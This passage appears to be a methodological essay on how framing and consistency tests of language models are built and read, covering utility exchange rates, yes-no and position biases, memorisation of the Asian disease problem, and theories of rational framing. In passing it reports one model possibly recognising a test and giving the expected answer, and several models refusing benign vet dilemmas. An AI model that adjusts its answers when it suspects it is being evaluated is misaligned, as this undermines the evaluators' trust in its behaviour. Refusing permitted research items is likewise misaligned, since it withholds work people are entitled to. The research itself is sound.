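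One reader did this rerun with a single new template and wasn't sure the remaining differences were distinguishable from noise. Even with the original wording, the rerun gave 6.2 American lives, compared with roughly 10 in the paper. But the drop from about 6 to below 2 is still large, and it appeared in both comparisons.

Mazeika and colleagues translated the prompts into other languages, introduced typing errors, changed the option labels, reworded the question and placed it after long passages of software code. GPT-4o's utilities stayed highly correlated throughout. None of these changes added information about what would happen to the people an option leaves out, so the checks could not have detected the effect of omitting it.

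### News or choices

The reader suggested that the model may be judging which piece of news it would prefer to hear rather than which group to save. The word "observations" in the prompt encourages this interpretation. Under it, learning that Christians have been saved implies nothing about what happened to the Muslims in the other option.

News about a rescue also carries information about the danger. In the reader's example, news that a Nigerian was saved from malaria is plainly good, because the disease is common in Nigeria. News that an American was saved from malaria is more ambiguous, because it could also mean that malaria is spreading in the United States. Someone could therefore prefer the first report while valuing both lives equally.

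Suppose an agent values every life equally but expects some people to die. Let *p*ₓ be the probability it gives to the death of a person in group *X* before it hears any news. News that *N*ₓ of them have been saved is then worth *p*ₓ*N*ₓ lives to the agent. If *p* is 0.6 for one group and 0.1 for another, the agent is indifferent between news of one rescue in the first group and news of six in the second. A researcher who took this indifference as a measure of how the agent values lives would report an exchange rate of 6.

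When both groups' fates are stated, the first option is worth *p*₁*N*₁ − (1 − *p*₂)*N*₂, because the deaths in the second group are worse than the agent expected. The second option is worth *p*₂*N*₂ − (1 − *p*₁)*N*₁. Subtracting the second value from the first leaves *N*₁ − *N*₂. The prior expectations cancel, so the agent saves the larger group and the exchange rate is 1.

The probabilities are invented, and the explanation fits countries better than religions. There is no obvious reason for a model to expect atheists to die of terminal illness far more often than Christians, yet the ratio between those two groups fell just as sharply. A model may also have been responding to the group names. Each original option names only one group, so any favourable or unfavourable association with that name counts for or against the whole option. When both fates are stated, each option names both groups.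 The new wording also adds a mention of deaths, so the rerun can't show which change mattered.

Mazeika, the paper's first author, replied that the team had designed the prompts this way. They wanted the model to evaluate states of the world relative to an assumed baseline, and did not intend the options to exclude each other. Saying that the options exclude each other would change the states being compared, so Mazeika wouldn't expect the utilities to stay exactly the same. A related limitation described in the paper is that a model may assign little value to the observation that cancer has been cured if it believes this has already happened.

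But Mazeika rejected the malaria example because the prompts mention only "terminal illness", which exists everywhere, so mentioning it adds no information about a country. Mazeika also argued that prompts describing people "who would otherwise die" make the exclusivity fairly clear. The reader replied that this was hard to reconcile with Mazeika's earlier reply, and that file names in the released code suggested the published chart came from prompts without that phrase. The discussion ended without an agreed explanation for the drop.

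The first reply is a reasonable defence of the method, but it weakens the headline result. If the options are pieces of news judged against a baseline, then "ten American lives for one Japanese life" is a ratio between two updates that depends on what the model already expected, and it doesn't show whom GPT-4o would save. If the options do exclude each other, the two wordings are equivalent, and the change in the ratios is a framing effect.

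The utility function's good fit can't show which of these is right, because the 92% figure measures how well GPT-4o's answers fit together under one prompt. The agent in the calculation above would give perfectly orderly answers whether or not the second fate was stated, but a researcher would infer an exchange rate of 6 from one set of answers and 1 from the other.

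## Answer order, answer words, sampling and memorised problems

A model that values the outcomes identically in both frames can still show a framing gap because of the order of the options, the words or letters it has to answer with, the randomness of its replies or its memory of the problem. These factors can also hide a real gap.

### The pull towards "no"

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* describes someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. One version of the question is whether to leave the call and help, and the other is whether to stay on the call instead of helping. Anyone who answers "no" to one should answer "yes" to the other, but language models tend to answer "no" to both.

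*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared this yes-no bias in people and in GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. On everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts, reversing the question shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

The models also had a strong omission bias, a preference for doing nothing. They chose the altruistic option about half the time when it required a change, such as quitting a job, and 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. A coherent agent could defend that pattern because acting and not acting are different, but it could not defend the yes-no bias this way, because only the question changes.

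Training for chat may cause both biases, though the evidence comes from one family of models. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), the chat version of Llama 3.1 showed both. Neither bias appeared in the version without chat training or in Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments.

### Taking the bias apart

When a prompt ends with "answer yes or no", a model that replies "no" may favour the option printed last, the word "no", or the negative answer whatever word expresses it. Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, separated these effects by flipping every irrelevant feature of the question in balanced pairs. Huang took nineteen of the twenty dilemmas word for word from Cheung and colleagues. The first version appeared in July 2026, and Huang later expanded the study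 to ten leading models in 23 configurations, with 1.35 million trials. The main analysis of the expanded version uses 18 dilemmas, because several models refused to answer the two about a vet.

The basic pair differs by one verb, with "Do you approve" in one question and "Do you oppose" in the other. A respondent who treats these as opposites says "yes" to one exactly as often as "no" to the other. The bias is therefore

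*b* = *P*(yes to "approve") + *P*(yes to "oppose") − 1,

which is 0 for a consistent respondent and −1 for one that always says "no". The respondent's stance on the dilemma cancels out, because it raises one probability by as much as it lowers the other.

Reversing the printed order then splits *b* into a pull from the word, *w*, and a pull from the position, *o*:

- with "yes or no", *b* = *w* + *o*
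- with "no or yes", *b* = *w* − *o*

For Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning turned off, the bias *b* was −0.74 when "no" came last. About −0.40 of that came from the word itself and −0.33 from its position, so with "no" first the bias would be about −0.07. Depending on the order chosen, a researcher who used only one could conclude that this model almost always says "no" or that it has hardly any bias. On Cheung and colleagues' wording, a Claude Sonnet model had a bias of −0.12. Averaging over both orders changed this to +0.01, though the confidence interval ran from −0.12 to +0.16.

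The word "no" still expresses the negative answer, so Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with letters. Some prompts used A for yes and B for no, and others swapped them. Combining two verbs, two letter assignments and two printed orders gives eight versions. Suitable averages over the eight isolate the effects of stance, position, letter and verdict (the pull towards answering in the affirmative or the negative).

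The July version found no verdict pull in any leading model, but the larger version found it in several. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning scored +0.42 on a scale from −1 to +1, which means it gave the answer that stood for "yes" about 71% of the time, even though half the questions asked whether it approved and half asked whether it opposed.

This result depends on how the researcher reverses the question. When Huang rewrote the whole question to ask about the alternative action, Luna's verdict pull fell to +0.13, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. "Approve" and "oppose" aren't perfect opposites, since someone with no firm view might say "no" to both. Part of any such score may therefore reflect the choice of verbs.

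Numerical ratings were much steadier than forced yes-or-no answers. Huang had the models rate each action and its alternative in 24 versions that varied the scale, its direction and the wording. On an axis from −1 to +1, a model's ratings of one dilemma typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 between versions, while its ratings of different dilemmas spanned at least 1.35. The models' views were therefore fairly stable, and forcing a yes-or-no answer added much of the inconsistency. When the models described in their own words what they would do, 97.5% of the replies committed to a course of action, and those choices correlated strongly with the ratings (a median of 0.87). However, all of these versions kept the text of the dilemma fixed, so they don't show that a model's ratings would stay stable if the dilemma were reworded from lives saved to deaths.

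### Order and letters in a disease test

Disease-type tests usually ask for A or B, which avoids the word "no", but an option's position and label can still affect the model's choice. In Huang's letter versions, Claude Sonnet 5 without reasoning chose the answer printed last about 61% of the time. Claude Opus 5 without reasoning had a pull of 0.32 towards one of the letters A and B, but only 0.01 when the labels were 1 and 2. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers are highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that biases from how the options were presented had confounded earlier findings about models' moral judgements.

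Option order can create a framing gap if it differs between frames. For example, a model with no preference between the programmes might pick the last option 61% of the time. If the sure option comes first in the gain frame and last in the loss frame, the model picks it 39% of the time in the gain frame and 61% in the loss frame, a gap of −22 points. The opposite arrangement gives a gap of +22 points, which looks like a human framing effect.

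Using both orders equally often in each frame removes this false gap. Chandramouli and Gernand approximated this by randomising the position of the sure option on every run.

### What an average can hide

Balancing the order of the options removes position bias from the average but not from the individual answers, and a strong bias can hide a real framing effect. Suppose that, based on the wording alone, a model would choose the sure option 80% of the time in the gain frame and 20% in the loss frame, a gap of 60 percentage points. Suppose it also strongly favours whichever option comes first, by 4 units of log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of choosing an option).

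| | Sure option first | Sure option second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain frame | 99.5% | 6.8% | 53% |
| Loss frame | 93.2% | 0.5% | 47% |

The underlying effect of the wording is as strong as before, but the position of the sure option now decides nearly every answer, so the balanced test gives a gap of only 6 points. A researcher who published only the averages would report that the model hardly responds to framing. The separate columns show that moving the sure option changes its share by about 93 points, which left this test little chance of detecting any other effect.

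Huang describes the same pattern with an equation for a forced choice between two answers:

*P* = σ((*θ* ± *m*)/*s*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

Here *θ* is the model's stance, *m* is the push from an irrelevant feature, and *s* measures how loosely the answers follow the stance. With *m* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.2, an undecided model (*θ* = 0) gives a particular answer 82% of the time in one version and 18% in the other. A model with a firm view (*θ* = 0.8) gives that answer 99.6% and 92% of the time, so the same push changes its answers much less.

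A small bias can therefore mean that the push has little effect on the model or that the questions were too easy to reveal its effect. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, yet its estimated push from the answer word was only −0.03 (interval −0.12 to +0.09). Gemini 3 Flash also had almost no average bias, but it was close to undecided on only three dilemmas, and according to the equation its flat average comes from two larger pushes in opposite directions. The disease problem is a sensitive test for a model that maximises expected survivors, because the two options tie, but order and labels also matter most on questions of this kind.

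Huang tested the equation by using it to predict Claude Haiku 4.5's biases on ten new dilemmas. The predicted word pull was −0.44 and the observed one was −0.49. For position, the predicted value was −0.37 and the observed one was −0.32. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39, and reusing the average from the old dilemmas worked better for position. The equation is better at explaining why a bias can go unseen than at predicting particular answers.

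Opposite contradictions can also cancel out in a model's overall lean towards "yes" or "no". Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, had 14 models judge texts by answering a question and its negation, such as whether a reply is toxic and whether it is non-toxic. Qwen 2.5 1.5B contradicted itself in 48% of pairs on average, but its overall lean towards "yes" was only 0.2 points, because pairs with two yeses offset pairs with two noes. Even the most consistent model, GPT-5-mini, contradicted itself in 5.7% of pairs.

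Similar cancelling may explain Huang's results for GPT-5.6 Luna. Its bias on ordinary yes-or-no questions appeared small, staying between −0.07 and −0.09 at every level of reasoning. Over the same levels, its verdict pull on the letter versions fell from 0.42 to 0.22. The yes-or-no score adds the separate pulls together, so it can stay nearly constant while they change.

Reasoning usually weakened the larger biases. At maximum effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6's position bias fell from −0.13 to −0.02, but its bias towards the word "no" remained. Some models also did not always produce the reasoning that Huang requested. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 produced none in 96.5% of calls. Comparisons between reasoning and conversational models should therefore record how much each model reasoned.

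### Random answers

Even without any of these biases, a model that rates two options equally and picks at random will often give different answers in the two frames. Suppose it takes the sure option half the time in both frames. Out of 100 pairs of answers, one from each frame, about 25 will both be the sure option, 25 will both be the gamble, and 50 will differ. Half of those differing pairs will match the human pattern. Two answers to the same prompt would also differ half the time, so the frame has no effect here.

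In the general case, the model chooses the sure option with probability *p* in the gain frame and *q* in the loss frame, and each answer is drawn independently.

- Disagreement between frames: *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)
- Disagreement between repeats of one prompt, averaged over the two frames: *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)
- Difference: (*p* − *q*)²

The extra disagreement caused by the frame is the square of the framing gap. For GPT-4.1 with no information cards, the rates of 100% and 38.3% imply disagreement in 61.7% of pairs between frames and 23.6% of pairs between repeats of the same frame. The difference is 38.1 points, or 0.617 squared. A gap of 10 points adds only 1 point of disagreement, so small effects are easier to find by comparing the two percentages directly than by counting contradictory pairs.

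The baseline has to come from the same model, because models differ greatly in how consistently they answer the same prompt. When Huang sent identical prompts again days or weeks later, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 98.8% of the time, Claude Haiku 4.5 97.5% and GPT-5.6 Luna 85.6%. If 14% of answers differed between two frames, that would be within Luna's ordinary variation but more than ten times Sonnet 4.5's. These figures also reflect any changes the companies made to the models in the meantime.

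Repeating the same question can't replace testing different wordings, though. In Huang's rating questions, random variation between repeats accounted for about 10% of the variance across versions in the typical configuration, and the form of the question accounted for the rest. In 40% of cases, every repeat gave the same rating.

Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the randomness, but it exaggerates small shifts near a tie and hides large shifts that stay on one side of it. If a model's probability of taking the sure option falls from 51% to 49%, the gap is about 2 points at a temperature of 1.0 and 100 points at 0. If it falls from 95% to 60%, the gap is 35 points at 1.0 and zero at 0. For the same reason, the 34-point shift in Jev's probabilities barely showed in its choices.

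### Memorised problems

The Asian disease problem appears in textbooks, lecture notes and thousands of papers, often followed by the usual results, so language models' training data probably contains it many times. *Machine Psychology* (2023) warned that GPT-3's human-like biases might come from test material that had leaked into its training data. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, argue more broadly that models tend to replicate the most common patterns of word use in their training data.

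Memorisation can produce a framing gap or remove one. A model may repeat the usual human answers it has learned, though not necessarily in the original percentages. If it always gave the majority answer for each frame, its gap would be 100 points, twice the human one. A model may also recognise a famous test of rationality and give the same answer in both frames because it was trained on text that describes consistency as correct. That model could still answer inconsistently when the decision is an unfamiliar one about a budget or a flood.

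Changing a problem's numbers is one way to check for memorisation. Jones and Steinhardt found a gap of 49 points in GPT-3 when the gamble's chance of success was below one-half, as in the original problem, but only 29 points averaged over all the chances they tried. Memorisation of the original could explain this difference, but so could GPT-3's general preference for likely gambles, which left little room for a gap at high chances of success.

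Changing the story is a stronger check. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B on the textbook scenario and on invented, non-medical ones. Some prompts named the psychological test and others didn't, and the model gave about 160 answers for each combination.

| | Framing gap, textbook scenario | Framing gap, invented scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt does not name the test | near 0 | near 0 |
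| Prompt names the test | 62 points | 79 points |

When the prompt named the test, the model took the sure option in the textbook scenario 99.4% of the time in the gain frame and 37.5% in the loss frame. The gap was larger on the invented scenario, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the model had been recalling the published result for the textbook one. The model seems to have learned the general pattern of a framing effect and to produce it on new material when the prompt mentions one. It may also have detected that it was being tested and given the expected result, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

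When the prompt didn't name the test, the gap was near zero on the invented scenario too, so memory of the textbook wording probably doesn't explain this model's consistency. But the model chose the sure option almost every time in both frames, which left little room for a framing effect to show. The consistency also depended on the rest of the prompt. Adding a persona (an instruction to answer as a particular kind of character) lowered the share of sure choices to around 50% in both frames. With both the persona and the name of the test, the gap on the invented scenario reversed to −46 points. Each kind of scenario had only one pair of texts, so some of these differences may come from the particular stories.

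Jev showed a human-like shift on the original disease problem but not on an edited version, which suggests that it had memorised the famous text. Memorisation can't fully explain the results for every model, though, because the six that Chandramouli and Gernand tested also showed framing gaps in scenarios about money, equipment and forests.

Giving a familiar problem a new story may leave other clues to its identity. Chandramouli and Gernand's scenarios all keep the original numbers, which a model could recognise without any mention of a disease. Even with new numbers, a model that has learned how people respond to gains and losses can apply that pattern to a case it has never seen.

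Memorisation is also harder to rule out in the disease problem than in Huang's study, even though most of Huang's dilemmas were already public. Huang's versions of each dilemma share the same story, so memorisation alone would not explain an answer that changes with the printed order. In the disease problem, each frame has its own well-known majority answer, and a model that has memorised both will produce a framing gap without weighing the outcomes.

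## When different answers to equivalent descriptions are reasonable

A respondent might read "200" as exactly 200, work out what happens to the other 400 people, and still answer the two versions of the disease problem differently. Tversky and Kahneman regarded this as irrational. In 1986 they concluded that "no theory of choice can be both normatively adequate and descriptively accurate", because a theory that describes how people choose must include framing effects, while one that says how they should choose must exclude them. Their critics reply that equivalent descriptions can give a rational person different grounds for choosing, or can leave that person free to choose either option.

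### What a speaker's wording reveals

A listener can learn different things from two logically equivalent descriptions, because the speaker chose which one to use. Sher and McKenzie (2006) call this information leakage in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*. In their view, a framing effect is irrational only if the descriptions are also information equivalent, meaning that a listener can't infer anything relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them.

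They tested this with two plastic cups, one full of water and one empty. Participants poured water from one into the other, leaving the same amount in each, and then had to put either "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup" in a marked place. Either cup satisfied either request, but participants were more likely to pick the cup that had started full when the request was for a half-empty one. *The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components in Static and Dynamic Descriptions* (Pander Maat, Staal and Holleman, 2021) describes a Dutch replication in which 84% of those who had to hand over the empty cup chose the one that had started full, compared with 40% of those who had to hand over the full cup.

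The reasoning is Bayesian. Let *C* be a background fact that matters to the listener. If speakers are more likely to use wording A when *C* is true than when it is false, then *C* is more probable after the listener hears A than after hearing the equivalent wording B.

In another of Sher and McKenzie's experiments, participants rolled a die six times and described the result. Some dice had one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. When black came up three times, 83% of the people whose die had one black side described the result in terms of black, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. If a listener thinks the two dice are equally likely, hearing "black three times out of six" should raise their probability for the die with one black side to 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36), or about 70%. Hearing "white three times out of six" should lower it to 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.64), or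 about 21%. Both reports describe the same rolls, but a listener who treated them alike would be ignoring evidence about which die was rolled.

A doctor's choice of wording can also give a patient information. A surgeon might say that 90% of patients are alive five years after an operation, or that 10% are dead. Gigerenzer (2015), in *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, points out that the patient also needs to know how many survive without the operation, and neither statement includes that figure. In experiments by McKenzie and Nelson, between 80% and 94% of participants chose the survival wording when survival was lower without the treatment, and fewer did when it was higher. The wording is therefore a clue to the missing figure, and a patient who finds "90% alive" more encouraging may be using that clue sensibly.

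This shows that a listener could justify an attribute framing effect, but not that such inferences cause it. The traditional explanation, as Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe it, is that a word like "lean" has more pleasant associations than "fat". Claus noted in 2019 that the leakage experiments gave no direct evidence about the cause. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) reviews a 2017 study by Leong and colleagues that comes closer to direct evidence. People valued a basketball player more highly if he had "made 40% of shots" than if he had "missed 60%". A second group read one of these wordings and guessed how well a typical player shoots. A third group read one of those guesses along with both figures for the player, so they had no frame. Their ratings depended on which wording had produced the guess, and differed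 in much the same way as the first group's. People who knew a lot about basketball, and so had less need of a hint, showed a much smaller framing effect for the player but the usual one for a medical treatment.

### Stipulated outcomes

The argument is harder to apply to the disease problem. Whether a 90% survival rate is good depends on the alternatives, so a hint about them is useful. But the disease problem already specifies the results of both programmes, so learning that most programmes save fewer than 200 people wouldn't change the results of either one.

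The wording could still serve as advice if the reader thinks the author knows more than the text states or has better judgement about risk. But advice has to favour one option, and as McKenzie and colleagues point out, the standard problem describes both options as gains or both as losses. A defender of leakage therefore has to explain why a speaker who describes both options in terms of lives saved is recommending the sure one.

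Sher and McKenzie looked for such a link in 2008. They gave participants complete descriptions of both programmes, asked which one they preferred, and then had them describe the programmes to an imaginary committee. Among those who preferred the sure option, 81% described its outcome as people saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. If a committee member starts with even odds on which programme the speaker prefers, hearing "saved" raises the probability that the speaker prefers the sure option to about 63%, and hearing "die" lowers it to about 27%. The wording of the sure option therefore gives some information about the speaker's preference. But participants tended to describe the gamble in the same mixed way whichever programme they preferred, as a one-third chance that 600 people are saved and a two-thirds chance that 600 die. The standard versions never mix the two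 wordings, so the result doesn't show what a reader can infer from them.

Two other experiments made speakers choose a single frame for both options, with conflicting results. In an unpublished one by Sher and McKenzie, participants promoting the sure option used "saved" more often than those promoting the gamble. *Focus, Polarity and Framing Effects* summarises the other, a 2009 study by Van Buiten and Keren, in which speakers preferred the survival wording whichever programme they were promoting. If people usually talk this way, readers can't learn from the frame which programme to choose. McKenzie and colleagues, including Sher, accept that nobody has established that leakage is relevant to risky choices. Leakage is a good defence of many attribute framing effects, but so far a speculative one for the disease problem.

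### Frames that bring out different reasons

The philosopher Bermúdez argues that some framing effects can be rational even when the wording carries no new information. The main example in *Rational Framing Effects* (2022) is Macbeth, who prefers doing his duty to murdering the king, but prefers bravely taking the throne to doing his duty. He knows that taking the throne and murdering the king are the same act. Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical and thinks they can be rational because each description makes a real reason prominent that the other makes less prominent. Someone facing a hard choice should be able to look at it from several perspectives, and may find that they conflict.

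McKenzie and colleagues compare this with Sartre's student, who had to choose between leaving home to fight the Nazis and staying to support his mother. The student accepts both duties but has no principle for deciding between them. If one description of the choice emphasises his country and another emphasises his mother, he might favour a different choice each time without making a mistake about either duty.

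Bermúdez applies the idea to self-control, fairness and cooperation, and doesn't use it to justify the usual answers to the disease problem. In *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons*, a commentary on the article, Żuradzki (2022) argues that the idea could also apply to the classic experiments, because moral reasons may explain the shifts in people's answers. Possible moral reasons include wanting to guarantee that at least some people survive, which favours the sure option, and wanting to give everyone a chance of surviving, which favours the gamble.

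*Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives* (2022) rejects Bermúdez's central argument on the grounds that it confuses preferences between outcomes with preferences between aspects of outcomes. If Macbeth values the throne at +6, the murder at −10 and his duty at 0, he prefers the throne to his duty and his duty to the murder. Taking the throne by murder scores −4 overall, so he should do his duty however anyone describes the alternative. His preferences involve an ordinary trade-off, not a cycle. The commentary accepts that a frame can change behaviour by altering how someone perceives a particular aspect.

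Bermúdez could answer that Macbeth has no common scale on which to weigh ambition against loyalty, so he cannot add them up. That may be true of some tragic choices, but it is a less convincing defence of someone who answers a framing test after considering only the reasons that one wording brings out. If rationality requires looking at a decision from several perspectives, a careful respondent would consider both the guarantee and the chance of saving everyone in either frame. Other commentators similarly asked whether people select their frames rationally, since circumstances often determine the frame.

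Mandel (2022), in *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference*, objects that Bermúdez says little about whether the descriptions in framing experiments are equivalent, and that if they aren't, there may be no framing effect to defend. *Even simple framing effects are rational* (2022) argues that Bermúdez focuses on individuals reasoning about complex situations and neglects conversation, where ordinary inferences about a speaker's meaning can justify many simpler effects.

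### Ties

Indifference is a much simpler defence, because it doesn't depend on a speaker or on conflicting reasons. An agent that cares only about the expected number of survivors has no preference between the two programmes, so it can choose differently in each frame without contradicting itself. Even a framing gap of 100 points would be compatible with coherent preferences. McKenzie and colleagues accept indifference as an exception to the rule that an agent with a complete ranking will usually have one best option.

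A small change in the numbers breaks the tie. Suppose the sure option saves 250 people instead of 200, so that the loss frame reads "350 people will die", and the gamble stays the same. The agent now has to take the sure option in both frames, because switching to the gamble saves 250 − 200 = 50 fewer people in expectation. Switching would still be an error, though a smaller one, if the sure option saved 201 people.

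This holds only for an agent that cares only about the average. Someone who especially values the chance of saving everyone might reasonably give up 50 expected lives for it, but would then have to take the gamble in both frames. Suppose the utility of saving *n* people is *n*^*r*, where a higher *r* means a greater liking for risk and an agent with *r* = 1 cares only about the average. With 250 people saved for certain, the options tie for an agent whose *r* is about 1.25. Unequal options therefore remove the tie that makes the original problem uninformative for an agent with *r* = 1, though other agents can still face ties.

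### Preferences with gaps

Sher and McKenzie (2022), in *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects*, argue that description invariance presupposes complete preferences, meaning that for any two options a person prefers one or is exactly indifferent. They doubt that rationality requires this. Any small improvement to one option ends exact indifference, but someone who has no preference at all may still have none after the improvement. Someone might value a hat at between 10 and 20 dollars without having an exact price at which they would stop wanting it. If they buy the hat for 15 dollars after one description and decline it after another, neither decision goes against their values.

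The same can happen with lives. Suppose a person's attitude to risk is only roughly settled, so that any *r* from 0.8 to 1.5 fits their values equally well. The table gives each option's value as a share of the value of saving all 600 people.

| Sure option saves | Sure option, *r* = 0.8 | Sure option, *r* = 1.5 | Gamble | Do the person's values settle the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.33 | No |
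| 250 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.33 | No |
| 300 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.33 | Yes, sure option |

With 250 people saved for certain, the risk-neutral agent has to take the sure option, but this person may still choose either. At 300, the sure option is better for every *r* in the range, so switching to the gamble is an error for this person too. An inconsistent answer is therefore stronger evidence of irrationality when one option is much better than the other.

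### The case for invariance

Gaps in a person's preferences can excuse each of two choices without excusing the pair. In a study by Kahneman and Tversky, which McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge as a difficulty for their position, people made two decisions about money together:

- a sure gain of 240 dollars, or a 25% chance of gaining 1,000
- a sure loss of 750 dollars, or a 75% chance of losing 1,000

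Most people (73%) took the sure gain and then gambled on the loss. Together, these choices give a 25% chance of winning 240 dollars and a 75% chance of losing 760. The opposite choices give a 25% chance of winning 250 and a 75% chance of losing 750, which is 10 dollars better either way. The example shows how being cautious about gains and bold about losses can leave someone worse off by any standard, although it doesn't involve two descriptions of one decision. McKenzie and colleagues reply that such calibrated pairs may be rare outside the laboratory, and that people often protect themselves by sticking to an arbitrary choice.

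Several theorists have kept invariance as a norm but narrowed it. Sher and McKenzie's version requires the same decision whenever two descriptions are information equivalent. *On glasses half full or half empty* (Caamaño-Alegre, 2021) attributes a similar view to Bourgeois-Gironde and Giraud. Moscati adds that whether different answers are reasonable depends on what the respondent believes. For example, the 12th root of 4,096 is 2, but someone who hasn't done the calculation can reasonably believe that a quantity is at most 2 without believing that it is at most that root. Fisher accordingly states the principle for descriptions that obviously refer to the same outcome. Under any of these narrower norms, respondents would still have to answer both versions of the disease problem the same way if they see that the versions match, infer nothing from the wording, and have a definite preference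 between the programmes.

Kahneman later proposed a more lenient standard, under which people are incoherent only if, after considering both problems, they don't think the differences justify different choices. He and Tversky had only informal evidence of what respondents thought, but Frisch published figures in 1993. Among people who had just shown a framing effect on the disease problem, 69% in one experiment and 47% in another said the two versions should be treated the same.

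McKenzie and colleagues then tested whether arguments change people's minds. Participants answered both versions of a slightly modified disease problem, and 71% took the sure option in the gain frame, compared with 55% in the loss frame. After seeing the versions side by side, they rated how reasonable it was to answer them differently, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average rating was 0.4 overall and 1.3 among those who had shown a framing effect. Reading arguments for invariance and for looking at the problem from several perspectives made almost no difference. The figures cover only the 53% of participants who passed a comprehension question about the arguments, and the researchers note that Nielsen and Rehbeck got rather different results with another method.

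Slovic and Tversky suggested in 1974 that people should come to accept a truly rational principle as they understand it better. Invariance failed that test here, but the test is questionable because the researchers who understand these principles best still disagree about them.

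## Other consistency tests and what each holds fixed

Description invariance is only one requirement of coherent preferences. Researchers also test language models by turning gains into losses, restating probabilities, improving one option in steps, adding up separate decisions, or asking leading questions about facts. Papers often call these framing tests too, but the tests differ in what stays the same between questions and in what a changed answer means.

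| Test | What changes | What stays the same | What a coherent agent has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing test | The description | The outcomes | Choose the same option, unless the options tie |
| Sign reversal | Gains become losses | The amounts and probabilities | Nothing in particular |
| Complementary probabilities | Whether the text gives the chance of success or of failure | The chance of success | Give the same advice |
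| Graded outcomes | One option gets better | The alternative | Never choose the option less often as it improves |
| Paired gambles | The model makes two decisions | The total each combination pays | Avoid a combination that is worse in every case |
| Leading questions | The answer that the question suggests | The facts | Give the right answer each time |

### Turning gains into losses

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 language models and 360 people in the United States the same choices between money gambles. They concluded that reasoning models are insensitive to "gain/loss framing" and that conversational models are sensitive to it. The study used three pairs of options:

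- a 33% chance of 100, or a 34% chance of 96
- an 80% chance of 5,000, or 3,500 for certain
- a 10% chance of 7, or a 20% chance of 4

Ge and colleagues made the loss versions by putting the word "Lose" in front of each amount. Someone who takes the certain option in the second pair ends up 3,500 richer in one version and 3,500 poorer in the other. This sign reversal changes the outcomes, so description invariance doesn't apply to the two versions.

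The confusion between reflection effects and framing effects is old. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky used "reflection effect" for the pattern they found when they replaced gains with losses. *A Note Concerning Reflection Effects Versus Framing Effects* (Fagley, 1993) corrected an article that called framing effects reflection effects.

A test can compare gains with losses and still keep the final outcomes fixed if different starting sums offset the difference, as in the pair of money problems that Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3. In the 1979 results for people, as reported by the trade magazine Financial Advisor, 84% of one group took the sure gain, while 69% of another group chose to gamble when facing a loss. Ge and colleagues' questions have no starting sums to offset the difference between gains and losses.

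Their measure also assumes that a consistent agent will switch options. If *p* is the share of answers that choose a given option, then

frame consistency = 1 − the mean of |*p*(gain) − (1 − *p*(loss))|.

A model gets the top score of 1 if it chooses an option among gains exactly as often as it rejects that option among losses. In a framing test, by contrast, a consistent model chooses the option equally often in both versions.

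The switch is right for an agent that cares only about average money. The 80% chance of 5,000 is worth 4,000 on average, so this agent prefers it to a certain 3,500. Among losses, it prefers to lose 3,500 for certain, because the gamble loses 4,000 on average. But coherent agents don't have to be indifferent to risk. Suppose an agent values a change of *x* in its money at

*u*(*x*) = −exp(−*x*/2000),

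a standard utility function for someone who dislikes risk. Its expected utilities for the second pair are:

- certain gain of 3,500: −exp(−1.75) ≈ −0.17
- 80% chance of gaining 5,000: −0.8 × exp(−2.5) − 0.2 ≈ −0.27
- certain loss of 3,500: −exp(1.75) ≈ −5.75
- 80% chance of losing 5,000: −0.8 × exp(2.5) − 0.2 ≈ −9.95

The agent takes the certain option both times. It follows a single utility function, but its frame consistency on this pair is 1 − |1 − (1 − 1)| = 0, the lowest possible score.

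Several other respondents also get scores that have little to do with coherence:

| Respondent | Takes the gamble, gains | Takes the gamble, losses | Frame consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises average money | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Follows prospect theory (1992 estimates) | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Dislikes risk, as above | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Always picks the option printed first, gamble first | 100% | 100% | 0 |

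The last row matters because Ge and colleagues found that the order of the options strongly influenced conversational models. If the formula compares gain and loss questions with the options in the same order, as its definition suggests, a bias towards one position lowers the score even when the gain or loss wording doesn't affect the model's answers.

Ge and colleagues were surprised that people seemed much less sensitive to the frame than conversational models were. The coin toss may help to explain this. When they fitted a version of prospect theory to the answers, people's choices between losses with stated probabilities came out as almost random. A group that splits evenly on the loss questions can't score below 0.5, however it answers the gain questions.

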